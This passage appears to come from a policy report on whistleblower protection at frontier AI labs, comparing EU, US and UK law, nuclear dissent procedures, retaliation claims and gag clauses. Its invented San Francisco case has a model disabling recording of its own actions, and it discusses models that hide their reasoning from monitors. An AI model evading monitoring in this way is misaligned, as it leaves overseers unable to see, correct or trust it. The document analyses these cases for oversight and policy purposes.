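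OpenAI's European appendix describes this rule too loosely. According to the appendix, the law may protect public disclosure if staff have reported "internally and/or to a competent authority" and nobody acted in time. Under the Directive, an internal report alone is not enough. An employee who had told only OpenAI would need a more generous national law or one of the exceptions, such as an imminent danger to the public or a reasonable belief that the authority would not deal with the breach effectively. An employee who relied on the appendix could therefore go to a newspaper without legal protection.

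The Directive doesn't settle whether a suspended inquiry counts as inaction. An authority that tells the reporter it is waiting for another body, and explains why, has given her feedback. Whether waiting is "appropriate action" presumably depends on the danger. It might be appropriate if the report concerns a paperwork breach from last year, but hardly if it concerns a model that is still running.

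### Refusing a matter that is open elsewhere

The American nuclear regulator has detailed rules on when to turn a concern away. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NRC Differing Professional Opinion Program* (2023) lets the agency's employees and contractors challenge its established technical, legal and policy positions. Their situation resembles that of lab staff who disagree with a decision their own employer has made. A challenge goes through these steps:

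1. The employee discusses her disagreement informally with managers, unless circumstances prevented it.
2. She sends the program's manager a written statement of the agency's position, her own view and the consequences for safety. She can suggest people for the review panel.
3. The manager decides within 10 business days whether to accept the challenge, and may spend another 10 trying to settle it informally.
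4. The agency sets up a panel within 10 business days. It normally has three members, one of them from her list, and as far as possible excludes anyone who helped form the disputed position.
5. The panel reports within 75 business days.
6. A senior manager, normally the head of the office that took the position, decides within another 30. The panel's recommendations don't bind him.

These periods add up to the agency's overall goal of 135 business days, or 27 weeks. An employee, but not a contractor, can then appeal within 15 business days, and the agency aims to decide the appeal within 77 business days. All the agency's own periods are goals, but extending the 135 days requires approval from the Director of the Office of Enforcement, with reasons and a new schedule.

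At the third step, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission manager turns away positions still under staff review, issues before the agency's commissioners, issues that belong in another procedure, and issues the employee has already raised, unless she has significant new information. These exclusions could easily keep a concern from being heard, but several rules reduce that risk. The manager must give reasons and tell her what other routes she can try. She can object to draft documents through a separate non-concurrence process and still challenge the final version. The manager must alert the commissioners if her submission appears to involve an immediate danger to the public or bears directly on a decision before them. Using the program doesn't affect her right to go to the agency's inspector general, the Office of Special Counsel or Congress.

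The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) program for differing professional opinions is slow compared with some of the decisions it reviews. *NRC's Decision Making* (Lochbaum, 2017) describes a dispute at the Palo Verde nuclear plant in Arizona, where one of a reactor's two emergency diesel generators exploded during a test run. The licence let the reactor run for 10 days with only one generator. The owner asked for 21 days and then 62, and the NRC approved both requests. NRC staff filed differing professional opinions against the approvals. Under the program's current timing goals, a decision on such a challenge could arrive about four months after a 62-day permission had run out, even if the employee filed on its first day.

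The agency's rules do allow urgent cases to go faster. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Report on Improving NRC Organizational Culture* (2025) recommends that the agency continue to match its response to an issue's safety significance. A lab would also need to consider timing, because a moderately serious concern about a model due for release on Friday may need an answer sooner than a more serious one about a model still in design.

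The Directive leaves authorities less room to refuse. Member states may let an authority close a repetitive report, but only if it contains no meaningful new information compared with a past report and the procedures on that past report have concluded. An authority therefore cannot use this rule to close a second report while its inquiry into the first is still open. Even after the first inquiry ends, new facts or a change in the law can justify a different response, and an authority that closes a report must give the reporter its reasons. A colleague's independent account of the same event should arguably count as new information, since it makes the first account more credible.

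At OpenAI, Compliance may close a safety concern while the appropriate people are still making the decision, which is close to refusing to review it. The reporter then has no open case when her information could be most useful. The nuclear regulator also declines to review unfinished positions under its differing opinion program, but it gives employees a formal way to object to the draft. OpenAI's policy does not promise another procedure or a second review once the decision is final.

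If the decision has already been made, the reporter is in the situation the nuclear program was designed for. OpenAI could offer her a panel of people who had no part in the decision. Panels would take experts away from other work, and many disagreements wouldn't justify that, so OpenAI could limit panels to decisions that a reporter reasonably believes create a severe risk.

### Waiting for another inquiry to end

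Suspending a report is better than refusing it because the recipient keeps it on file, but somebody has to remember to restart the work. Two recipients may also wait for each other. For example, a company might postpone its review until the Attorney General's office has finished, while the office waits for the company's findings.

Federal employment law deals with a similar problem by letting workers move their cases after a fixed time. Under the 180-day rule in S. 1792, a worker who filed a retaliation complaint with the Labor Department on 1 June 2027 could take it to federal court after 28 November, unless she had caused the delay in bad faith. She would not need the department's permission or have to prove that it had been too slow.

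If the department reached a final decision in time, she could not use this route to start again before a trial court. Unlike Sarbanes-Oxley, which has the same 180-day rule, S. 1792 doesn't state that the court considers the case afresh. But the bill gives both sides the right to a jury, which suggests that its drafters expected a full trial.

OSHA may postpone its decision on a retaliation complaint under section 11(c) of the workplace safety law when the worker is pursuing the same dispute elsewhere, such as in arbitration. It may then accept the other result, provided that proceeding dealt adequately with the facts, was fair, and reached an outcome consistent with the purpose of the law. If the other body dismissed the case without a hearing, OSHA does not ordinarily treat the dispute as settled. Similarly, if an outside evaluator stops work because its contract has expired, a lab shouldn't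 treat that as a finding that the model was safe.

Courts have also limited how long one case can wait for another. In *Landis v. North American Company* (1936), the Supreme Court accepted that a judge may pause a lawsuit while a related one goes ahead, but held that a pause lasting until the end of any appeal in the other case went too far.

### Passing reports on and sharing the work

A transfer helps when a reporter has chosen the wrong recipient, which is easy to do. The Directive requires authorities to pass on misdirected reports. Within each authority, staff who receive a report that isn't theirs to handle must also forward it promptly "without modification" and may not reveal who sent it. The ban on changes matters for technical reports because a summary could leave out a log entry that an expert needs.

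Anthropic's three internal channels for AI safety make transfers likely, since one event may be an emergency, a suggestion for improvement and a possible breach of the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic may move a report to another procedure, but it guarantees anonymity only within its NAVEX tool. For example, an anonymous researcher might report that a team skipped a required test, and the company might decide that this is employee misconduct, which falls under a separate policy. The new investigators may want to interview her by name. Unless they keep talking to her through NAVEX, she may have to either identify herself or stop taking part in the case.

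SB 53 sends companies' incident reports to one state office and employees' warnings of catastrophic risk to another, a separation that LawAI calls "perhaps unusual". Each office may therefore have only one side's account of an incident, and SB 53 doesn't clearly require anyone to compare the two accounts.

According to LawAI, one advantage of employees' right to tell the Attorney General about a missing incident report is that it gives companies a reason to be open with their staff. A company can avoid needless reports by telling employees that it has already filed, though a company that wanted to keep an incident quiet might still prefer to risk a mistaken report.

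Someone who reports to the wrong office may not gain legal protection when the report is transferred to the right one. A covered employee might mistakenly send a warning about a lawful but catastrophic risk to the Office of Emergency Services, which then forwards it to the Attorney General. SB 53 protects an employee for disclosing information "to the Attorney General", and her employer could argue that she never did. She can reduce this legal risk by sending the same report to the Attorney General herself. Lawmakers could remove it by treating a transferred report as if she had made it to the correct office on the original date.

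In joint handling, two or more bodies keep the matter open and divide the work. They might agree that one will copy the logs, all will attend a single set of interviews, and each will reach its own conclusions. This avoids most duplicate work without requiring anybody to drop the case. However, the participant with the most resources, usually the company, may end up choosing which documents the others see. Outside evaluators are in a particularly weak position, because a lab that pays them can end the contract and SB 53 doesn't protect them.

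### One incident in three channels

The following invented case shows how much the choice of rule matters. In 2027, a large frontier developer in San Francisco plans to release its new model on 15 April. It deletes its detailed logs after 30 days.

- **22 February:** An outside evaluator begins investigating whether the model evades monitoring. Its contract covers only the test environment, and its report is due on 30 April.
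- **26 February:** During ordinary engineering work inside the company, the model disables the recording of its own actions for 40 minutes.
- **1 March:** An engineer who is a covered employee reports this through the anonymous internal channel.
- **2 March:** The company opens an incident review.
- **4 March:** A colleague, also a covered employee, writes to the Attorney General under her own name.
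- **18 March:** The engineer finds that the model did the same thing in a second run, and adds this to her report.

The table compares what happens if the company and the Attorney General's office both refuse matters pending elsewhere, both suspend them without a time limit, or handle them jointly with the evaluator.

| Date | Refusal | Suspension | Joint handling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March | The company closes its review because the evaluator is already studying the problem | The company pauses its review | The company copies the logs and gives them to the evaluator |
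| 5 March | The Attorney General's office turns the colleague away because the evaluator has the matter | The office files her letter and waits | The office tells the company to preserve evidence and agrees a plan for interviews |
| 18 March | The company rejects the second run as a duplicate | The company adds it to a file that nobody is reading | The evaluator examines both runs |
| 28 March | The company's system deletes the logs of the first run | The system deletes them here too | Copies survive |
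| 15 April | The company releases the model | The company releases the model | The company decides on the release with the evidence in front of it, and the state knows the risk |
| 30 April | The evaluator reports that the model passed its tests | The evaluator reports the same, and both inquiries restart without the logs | The evaluator reports on the tests and on both real runs |

If the company and the state both refuse to investigate, each decision looks reasonable by itself, because both have grounds to think that a qualified evaluator is studying the model's behaviour. But neither checks what the evaluator's contract covers, so nobody investigates the event that the two employees reported. The evaluator's favourable result may then make later reports harder to believe.

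The company's refusal would probably also break California law, because SB 53's rules on internal reports make no exception for matters already open in another channel. The Attorney General's office must by law refer hotline calls to the appropriate authority, which is different from turning callers away.

Suspension does slightly better because the reports are still on file on 30 April. Most of the harm comes from two features the company and the state could change. Copying the logs before the pause would have preserved the evidence, and with a 30-day limit on the pause, the company would have resumed work on 2 April, 13 days before the release.

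None of the three rules pauses the company's own incident-reporting duties. If what the engineer reported on 1 March is a critical safety incident, the company must report it in New York by 4 March and in California by 16 March, even if others are investigating. A company that waited until 30 April because of the evaluator's work would miss both deadlines.

The joint version's timeline is optimistic. Three sets of lawyers could easily spend two weeks negotiating over confidentiality, which would use up much of the time before the release. The joint version also puts the colleague at risk, because she gave her name to the state but not to her employer. If the Attorney General's office forwards her letter, the company learns who wrote it. The office could instead ask the company for the records of every run in late February, which would produce the same logs without pointing to her. The office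 would also need to keep its power to act alone, so that it could subpoena the evidence if the company was slow to hand it over.

### Safeguards for parallel reports

No single rule suits every case, but a few safeguards would prevent most of the losses in the example.

Every report should have a recorded receipt date that stays with it after a transfer. The Directive requires companies and authorities to keep a record of every report they receive. The recipient should also give the reporter a dated copy, or let an anonymous reporter download one. The date shows when the company learned of an incident. It also shows whether the employee had reported to a particular body before her employer punished her, which was decisive in *Digital Realty*.

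A recipient should secure logs, model versions and messages before deciding whether to refuse, pause or transfer a report. This takes little effort and makes a mistaken decision much easier to correct.

Before refusing a report, the recipient should confirm that the other inquiry covers the same event and has access to the evidence. In the San Francisco case, one phone call to the evaluator would have been enough. If the recipient still refuses, it should give reasons and name another route, as the nuclear regulator does.

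If a lab suspends its inquiry because the same matter is open in another channel, thirty days is a reasonable starting point for a time limit, though that figure is a judgement that no study supports. Someone outside the inquiry should have to approve any extension in writing, and the suspension should end before the company releases the model in question. After the time limit, the reporter should be able to take the matter elsewhere without asking permission, as workers can when the Labor Department takes more than 180 days. Prosecutors may sometimes need longer to protect a criminal investigation. The company could then keep postponing interviews, but it should still address the danger, for example by restricting what the model can do.

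**Acceptance of new information.** A second run, a second witness or a change in the release date should reopen the question of whether to wait. The nuclear regulator asks for "significant" new information before it reconsiders an issue. That standard is sensible after a full review by a panel, but too strict for a report that nobody has investigated yet.

When a report is transferred to another channel, the new recipient should be bound by the promises of anonymity or confidentiality made to the whistleblower. If the new recipient can't keep them, the first recipient should ask the whistleblower before sending anything that could identify them.

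The reporter needs to know that her report is on hold and when the hold ends, because she may have to decide whether to go to another body. Telling her can conflict with the secrecy of an outside investigation, such as one by the SEC. In that case, the recipient can still give her the end date without saying whom it is waiting for.

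## Protection against retaliation and silencing contracts

A law against retaliation gives an engineer a legal claim if her lab dismisses her for reporting a danger, but it usually can't prevent the dismissal. The value of that claim depends on what she has to prove, what she can win, and what she signed when she took the job.

### The steps of a retaliation claim

Suppose a covered employee at a large frontier developer in California tells her director on 1 March that the lab skipped a test it had promised in its safety framework. On 20 March the director takes her off the project. On 10 April the lab dismisses her and says it is because she sent evaluation logs to her personal email account.

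She first has to show that she made a protected report. This should be easy, because skipping the test departs from the framework and so breaches SB 53, and she reported it to a director who has authority over her. It doesn't matter if the director already knew the test had been skipped. In *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's* (2023), a bartender had complained to a nightclub's owner that he owed her wages, which he presumably knew. The California Supreme Court held that section 1102.5 of the Labor Code covers reports of things the listener already knows. The ruling matters at labs because the person who hears a complaint there has often made the decision being complained about.

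The lab must also have known or suspected that she was the reporter. Her director heard her report in person, but an anonymous reporter has to prove that someone involved in the decision had guessed who they were. Section 1102.5 also protects people whose employer only believes that they have reported or are about to. SB 53's own rule doesn't mention such beliefs, so an employee may have no claim under it if a lab mistakenly fires them for a colleague's warning of catastrophic risk.

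The whistleblower must also show that her employer took adverse action against her. Dismissal clearly counts. Removal from a project probably counts if it damages her pay or prospects, and exclusion from a share sale probably does too, but a manager's coldness doesn't.

The causal link is harder to prove, because managers seldom write down that they are punishing someone for a report. The employee can point to timing, internal messages, changing explanations, and colleagues who kept their jobs after doing what she was supposedly fired for. Since 2024, California law has presumed retaliation when the punishment comes within 90 days of certain protected acts, including reports of legal violations, though the employer can rebut the presumption. Her dismissal came within that window, after 40 days, but the presumption doesn't appear to extend to SB 53's reports of catastrophic risk, which are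 covered in a different chapter of the Labor Code.

Finally, the lab can defend itself by proving that it would have dismissed her over the logs anyway. It would need to show how it treats employees who send logs home but have reported nothing. If they usually get only a warning, the defence is weak.

Outsiders can almost never tell whether an employer's stated reason for a dismissal is a pretext. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive who had opposed a launch and warned of risks to children weeks earlier. The company denied any connection and accused her of sexually discriminating against a male colleague, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues argue that almost nobody could prove such a dismissal was retaliation, and that everyone still at the company learns from it. A court can at least order the company to hand over its emails, and if those are inconclusive, the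 burden of proof determines who loses.

### Who has to prove what

SB 53 splits the burden of proof between the employee and the lab, which LawAI counts among the law's advantages. The employee must show that her report was more likely than not a contributing factor in the decision, though it needn't be the main reason. The lab must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have made the same decision for legitimate, independent reasons. If a judge finds that the report played some part, but thinks it 60 per cent likely that the lab would have dismissed her over the logs anyway, the lab loses because 60 per cent falls well short of the clear and convincing standard.

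This test already governed claims under section 1102.5, and SB 53 copies it. Some courts had still applied an older test to those claims, which required the employee to show that the employer's stated reason was false. The California Supreme Court rejected the older test in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* (2022). An employee who broke a rule can therefore still win, unless the employer proves that it would have fired her for that alone.

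The Supreme Court took a similar position on Sarbanes-Oxley, the statute on fraud at public companies, in *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024). Trevor Murray analysed mortgage-backed securities at the bank and had to certify that his published research was independent. He told his supervisor that two leaders of the trading desk were pressing him to slant it, and UBS dismissed him in February 2012. A jury found for him, but an appeals court threw out the verdict because the trial judge hadn't told jurors that Murray must prove retaliatory intent. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision, holding that Murray had to prove that his report contributed to the dismissal, but not that anyone at UBS bore him ill will. The Court gave the example of an employer who moves a whistleblower because it thinks he would be happier in another job. The same reasoning would apply to a lab director who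 takes a whistleblowing engineer off safety testing "for her own good".

The ruling helps reporters less than it first appears to. In February 2025 the appeals court threw out Murray's verdict again because the judge had told jurors that a factor contributes if it "tended to affect" the decision. The court held that the factor must actually have affected the decision, which left Murray facing another trial thirteen years after his dismissal.

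| Law | What the reporter must prove | What the employer must then prove |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and section 1102.5 | Her report contributed to the adverse act | By clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted anyway for legitimate, independent reasons |
| Sarbanes-Oxley | The same, with no need to prove retaliatory intent | By clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted anyway |
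| S. 1792, if enacted | The same at the Labor Department; unclear in court | The same at the Labor Department; unclear in court |
| EU Whistleblowing Directive | She reported and suffered harm | It had duly justified grounds |
| UK Employment Rights Act 1996 | Her report was the main reason for a dismissal, or a material influence on lesser harm | Usually, what its real reason was |

The U.S. Senate bill S. 1792 leaves the burdens of proof in court unclear. It applies the "legal burdens of proof" of the aviation whistleblower law to complaints at the Labor Department, but its rules for court actions don't mention burdens. Sarbanes-Oxley applies the aviation burdens to both, and courts might do the same under S. 1792. But the bill forbids retaliation "because of" a report, and in other employment laws the Supreme Court has read those words to require a worker to prove that she would otherwise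 have kept her job. If courts followed that reading, an employee could have a harder case in court than at the department. Congress could prevent the dispute by adding a sentence that specifies the burdens for court actions.

### What a successful claim brings

For an employee who is still at work or was just dismissed, SB 53's most useful remedy is an early injunction. She can ask a court to order the lab to keep or reinstate her while the case continues, if she shows reasonable cause to believe that a violation occurred. The court must consider the chilling effect on other covered employees as well as the harm to her, and an appeal doesn't suspend the order. The lab may still discipline her for conduct unrelated to the claim. An early injunction could matter in a safety dispute because an engineer reinstated after years of litigation can't do much about a model the lab has already released.

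California's Labor Commissioner can impose a penalty of up to $10,000 for a violation of the whistleblower rules, while the maximum for SB 53's other violations is $1 million. LawAI thinks $10,000 is too little to deter a company with more than $500 million in revenue. It accepts that a lawsuit for damages could deter a lab instead. That seems right, especially if damages include lost equity, but the threat of a lawsuit works only if the employee is willing to spend years suing, and she can settle in private.

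Under Sarbanes-Oxley, an employee who wins a retaliation case gets reinstatement, back pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs. Dodd-Frank doubles the back pay for people who reported to the SEC.

### How contracts silence people

Retaliation law helps employees after an employer has punished them for speaking, but a silencing contract can keep them from speaking at all, because they fear losing a lawsuit or their savings. An unenforceable contract may have the same effect, since few people pay a lawyer to find out whether a court would enforce it.

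| Clause | What it does | Main limits on it |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Forbids her to share company information | SB 53 and section 1102.5, for protected reports; federal immunity for trade secrets |
| Non-disparagement | Forbids criticism, even if it rests on public facts | The same laws for protected reports; section 43J in the UK |
| Notice or consent | Makes her tell or ask the company before she contacts an agency | SEC Rule 21F-17, for contact with the SEC; SB 53 |
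| Waiver of awards | Lets her report but takes away the reward | Rule 21F-17, as the SEC applies it |
| Compulsory arbitration | Moves her claim from a public court to a private hearing | Sarbanes-Oxley, for claims under it; S. 1792, if enacted |

Federal arbitration law generally prevents states from banning arbitration clauses, so an employee with a good claim under SB 53 may have to argue it in private, where colleagues with the same complaint won't learn about it.

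SEC Rule 21F-17, adopted in 2011, forbids impeding anyone from communicating with the agency's staff about a possible securities violation, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The SEC doesn't have to show that the agreement silenced anyone. In 2015 it fined the engineering company KBR $130,000 for making witnesses in internal investigations sign a warning not to discuss them without the legal department's approval, though it knew of no one the warning had stopped from contacting the agency. The rule also applies to privately held companies, including AI labs. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a privately held company, for separation agreements that took away employees' right to whistleblower awards.

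The complaint that OpenAI employees' lawyers sent to the SEC in July 2024 relied on this rule. It alleged that the company's agreements required staff to get consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, made them waive whistleblower awards, and forbade disparagement without an exception for the SEC. The SEC had penalised similar terms elsewhere. OpenAI denied barring such disclosures, and the SEC does not appear to have announced any action against it over the agreements. The rule applies only to reports about possible securities violations, so it doesn't cover a newspaper article or a warning to a safety agency about a dangerous model.

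The Defend Trade Secrets Act's immunity for confidential reports to officials and lawyers isn't limited to securities violations. It also covers contractors, which makes it broader than California's whistleblower laws. Employers must mention the immunity in their confidentiality agreements. An employer that doesn't can still sue an employee, but can't recover extra damages or legal fees from that employee. A lab employee could easily miss that the immunity covers only trade secret claims, so an employer might still sue for breach of contract, and that it doesn't permit obtaining files through unauthorised access.

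In the UK, section 43J of the Employment Rights Act 1996 voids a contract term only to the extent that it would stop a worker from making a protected disclosure. A worker therefore cannot tell whether her contract forbids a disclosure until she knows whether the disclosure is protected.

### The lifetime clause at Google DeepMind

On 21 October 2026 Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at Google DeepMind in London, told the BBC that she had resigned over Google's work with the American and Israeli militaries, and that her contract in principle forbade her to criticise the company for life. The same day Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist who had also left over military work, posted the clause from a confidentiality agreement he signed in 2024. He wrote that it had no exemption for protected disclosures. International Business Times UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They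 Say Could Silence Criticism* reports that he had raised the clause in a formal protected disclosure in September and that nothing changed.

Staff then checked their own contracts, and some found the same words. Dozens discussed them on an internal messaging platform. NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks*, which summarises the Washington Post's reporting, describes employees who wanted freedom to tell the public about harms from AI. One of them doubted that the clause was enforceable and thought it must be meant to intimidate.

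On 30 October a Google executive told staff that the company would not enforce its non-disparagement clause against people who leave. On 3 November a spokesperson said that Google had recently removed the post-employment part of the clause from the terms for new hires. New hires still can't disparage the company while they work there, and existing contracts keep the lifetime ban. International Business Times UK points out that Google hasn't said whether it will amend those contracts.

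An internal promise not to enforce the clause gives former employees some protection, because one who relied on it could argue in an English court that Google may not go back on it. But a later executive could withdraw the promise for people who haven't yet spoken, and someone deciding whether to give an interview would have to trust it for the rest of her life. Google would lose little by amending the contracts if it doesn't intend to use the clause.

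Section 43J would probably not have settled the matter for Liguori. A protected disclosure must contain information that tends to show a crime, a breach of a legal duty, a danger to health or safety or another listed failure, and the worker must reasonably believe that disclosing it is in the public interest. Disclosures to the press must meet further conditions. The view that Google shouldn't sell AI to armies may be important to the public, but by itself it is an opinion about lawful business, which is the kind of speech that the clause affects most and that whistleblower law protects least.

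### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

OpenAI dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang on 1 October 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal report, which Hindustan Times republished as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

All three had argued for keeping models' chains of thought readable. A chain of thought is the text in which a model works through a problem, and researchers use it to see what the model is doing. In the summer Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal that companies avoid designs that hide this reasoning. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI channel whose members included chief scientist Jakub Pachocki. By August Balesni and others at OpenAI had written a similar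 proposal. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, and that after OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about it, he shared a version without company secrets with him.

Korbak was meanwhile OpenAI's main technical contact for METR, the nonprofit evaluator conducting the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack. METR hired Greenblatt on contract to help read the logs. Korbak says he communicated with Greenblatt on OpenAI's internal Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. He also says he warned colleagues that METR wouldn't get enough access.

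On 1 September, The Information claimed that OpenAI's Astra model used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI opened a leak investigation within weeks. Its security team asked the three employees to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to disappear. A week later, the company called them to simultaneous meetings and dismissed them.

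The two sides disagree about the reasons for the firings. *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026) quotes posts in which Korbak wrote that OpenAI blamed how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and nothing in writing. He believes the real reason was his warnings about monitoring. Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking. Wang says OpenAI cited her repeated access to an executive's email. She says she had asked the company to remove that access nearly a year earlier, opened one sensitive message by mistake, and reported it at once. All three deny giving confidential information to anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to The Information.

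OpenAI says the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a 9 October statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said its investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the researchers described in their public letter, and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It told NPR that each had violated policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI hadn't approved Signal but that using it wasn't the only reason for dismissal. She also said the company had no problem with Wang's email access in itself.

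OpenAI and the researchers agree that the company investigated a suspected leak before the dismissals, that the researchers had argued for more monitoring, and that Korbak's job included talking to METR. The company's public statements don't identify the information, the people who received it or the policies, so outsiders can't check its main claim. They also can't check the researchers' accounts of their exit meetings. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports the letter's claim that Balesni took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. The messages that might confirm or refute that claim are not public, and those set to disappear may no longer exist.

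On 29 October, twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, asked OpenAI what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. They also asked OpenAI to promise not to fire people who share safety information, and set a deadline of 13 November. Their letter calls the researchers "apparent whistleblowers", which OpenAI disputes. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the letter also cites a New York Times report about two other employees. Months before the Hugging Face attack, these employees had told executives that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models in testing, and the executives replied that the tests had to move fast.

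OpenAI has continued to work with outside evaluators. It said in the autumn that it had run a pilot in which researchers from METR and Redwood assessed its safety systems from inside the company. METR said OpenAI redacted some of the findings METR could share.

### Authorised work, protected disclosure and breach of confidence

Whatever the facts at OpenAI turn out to be, the case shows how easily a job duty can become a breach. An employee needs her employer's permission to talk to an outside evaluator, because whistleblower law protects her only when she talks to certain recipients, and an evaluator is not one of them. The table applies this to a hypothetical engineer in California whose lab has hired an evaluator to study its logs.

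| What she does | Has the lab authorised it? | Does whistleblower law protect it? | Is it a breach of confidence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the evaluator the agreed logs through the company's system | Yes | Probably not | No |
| Sends the same logs through an unapproved app | It has authorised the content but not the method | Probably not | Possibly, and she has broken a company policy |
| Tells the evaluator about a secret model design that the contract excludes | No | Probably not | Probably |
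| Tells the Attorney General, in confidence, about the same design as evidence that the lab broke its framework | No | Yes, if she has reasonable cause | The lab can't sue her under trade secret law if reporting is her only purpose |

The law protects an employee best when she reports to a state office, though that office may lack the expertise to understand her. She has almost no protection when she speaks to the outside evaluators her company chose for their expertise. Even in the first row, she depends on the lab later agreeing about what it permitted. S. 1792 wouldn't change this, because it protects reports to supervisors, agencies and Congress, but not to outside evaluators.

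If any of the three researchers sued under SB 53, their internal arguments might matter more than their contact with METR. A complaint to a manager that an investigation lacks access could be a protected report if the employee reasonably believed that the lab was breaking its framework or misleading the public. A proposal that the whole industry avoid a certain design looks more like a policy argument about future models, and a court might not find a specific and substantial danger in it. If the researchers showed that their reports were protected and contributed to the dismissals, OpenAI would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. How it treated other staff who used Signal would then matter. Korbak says people in Silicon Valley regard disappearing messages as basic good security. OpenAI could respond with evidence of the further violations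 it says it found.

Clear advance rules would prevent many such disputes. Anthropic has agreed to give METR's staff access much like that of its own employees. It has told its employees to share information with them except in certain categories it thinks are too likely to leak, including model architectures, so employees can check the list before they speak. Korbak has asked companies for such rules, and says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to third parties. OpenAI says it is "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes, but its staff can't easily rely on that without knowing what the three did.

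### The federal bills

S. 1792 would entitle a whistleblower who wins a retaliation claim to reinstatement with the same seniority, double back pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs and expert fees. The Labor Department or a court could also order any other appropriate remedy. The bill would forbid blacklisting and discrimination in a person's terms during or after employment. The post-employment protection should help former staff who hold equity.

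Doubling back pay may matter less at AI labs than elsewhere, because many researchers find new jobs quickly. Suppose a lab dismisses an engineer with a salary of $300,000, and she is out of work for six months. She has lost $150,000 in salary, which the bill would double to $300,000. The bill doesn't mention equity, so if she also lost $1 million in unvested shares, her award would depend mainly on whether a court treated them as back pay, which the bill would double, or as ordinary damages.

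No contract or policy could waive the rights and remedies in the bill, and no agreement could require a reporter to go through arbitration or mediation before seeking relief. Because the bill would be federal law, it wouldn't face the obstacle that prevents California from banning arbitration.

Grassley's original co-sponsors were two other Republicans and three Democrats. He tried to pass the bill quickly in late September 2026 but failed, and it was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500. Its supporters include the National Whistleblower Center, the Government Accountability Project and Representative Jay Obernolte, whose own FRONTIER Act has no whistleblower protection.

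The amendment with nearly identical text depends on the progress of the annual defence bill. The House passed its version on 22 July by 219 votes to 206. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* describes a provision for reporting AI incidents, but that provision concerns systems inside the Defense Department. A Senate vote to begin debate had failed on 14 July by 50 to 46, with Democrats opposed. Lau and colleagues report that in November members were still pressing to add chip export controls to the year-end defence bill, which suggests its contents were not settled. The whistleblower amendment does not appear to have been adopted.

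If the sponsors have to reintroduce the bill in the new Congress, they will face a 56 to 44 Democratic majority in the Senate. Grassley will lose his committee chair, but half of the original sponsors belong to the new majority.

### Gaps that would remain

Critics of the present law want wider protection than SB 53 or S. 1792 would give. LawAI objects that SB 53, unlike the EU Directive, doesn't protect reporters' relatives, and it sees no clear benefit in leaving them out. In the San Francisco area both members of a couple often work in AI, so a lab could punish an engineer through her husband's job.

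A less obvious weakness of S. 1792 is that it protects only a "lawful act". Suppose an employee gives a federal agency confidential test results about a danger that breaks no law. The bill covers reports of such dangers, but the immunity in trade secret law requires a suspected violation of law, and S. 1792 doesn't make it illegal for a lab to respond badly to a danger. The lab could argue that she disclosed a trade secret unlawfully, so the bill doesn't protect her. A court might well reject this argument because it would defeat much of the bill's purpose, but she would have to report at the risk that the court would accept it. Congress could remove that risk by extending the trade secret immunity to every disclosure that the bill covers.

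### The employers' case for confidentiality

Labs have serious reasons to restrict what their staff say. Foreign governments and competitors want their model weights and designs, and an encrypted chat on a personal phone is harder to protect than a company system. The Free Press Journal reports that weeks before the dismissals at OpenAI, police arrested a man for allegedly bugging sensitive discussions in an OpenAI meeting room. A company that can't discipline people for moving secrets through unapproved channels can't credibly promise a regulator that it will keep a dangerous model secure.

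Secrecy about designs can also serve safety. Pachocki called The Information's story about Astra "confused" but worried about starting an industry-wide race towards models that nobody can monitor. A report that a rival has gained power by hiding its model's reasoning could encourage other labs to do the same, even if the leaker wanted to stop them.

These arguments support tight rules on weights, designs and detailed instructions for causing harm, but they do little to justify a lifetime ban on criticism, which applies even when the speaker reveals nothing secret.

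Employers also fear false reports. An accusation that a lab hid a dangerous result can damage its reputation before anyone has checked it, and an employee who expects to lose her job could make a report so that the dismissal looks like retaliation. The clear and convincing standard makes that tactic more attractive, because an employer with an honest but poorly documented reason for the dismissal may lose the case. Some of these claims fail because neither SB 53 nor Sarbanes-Oxley protects an accusation the reporter has no reasonable basis for. A lab can deal with most of the others by recording performance problems when they occur and applying the same rules to employees who have complained and those who haven't.
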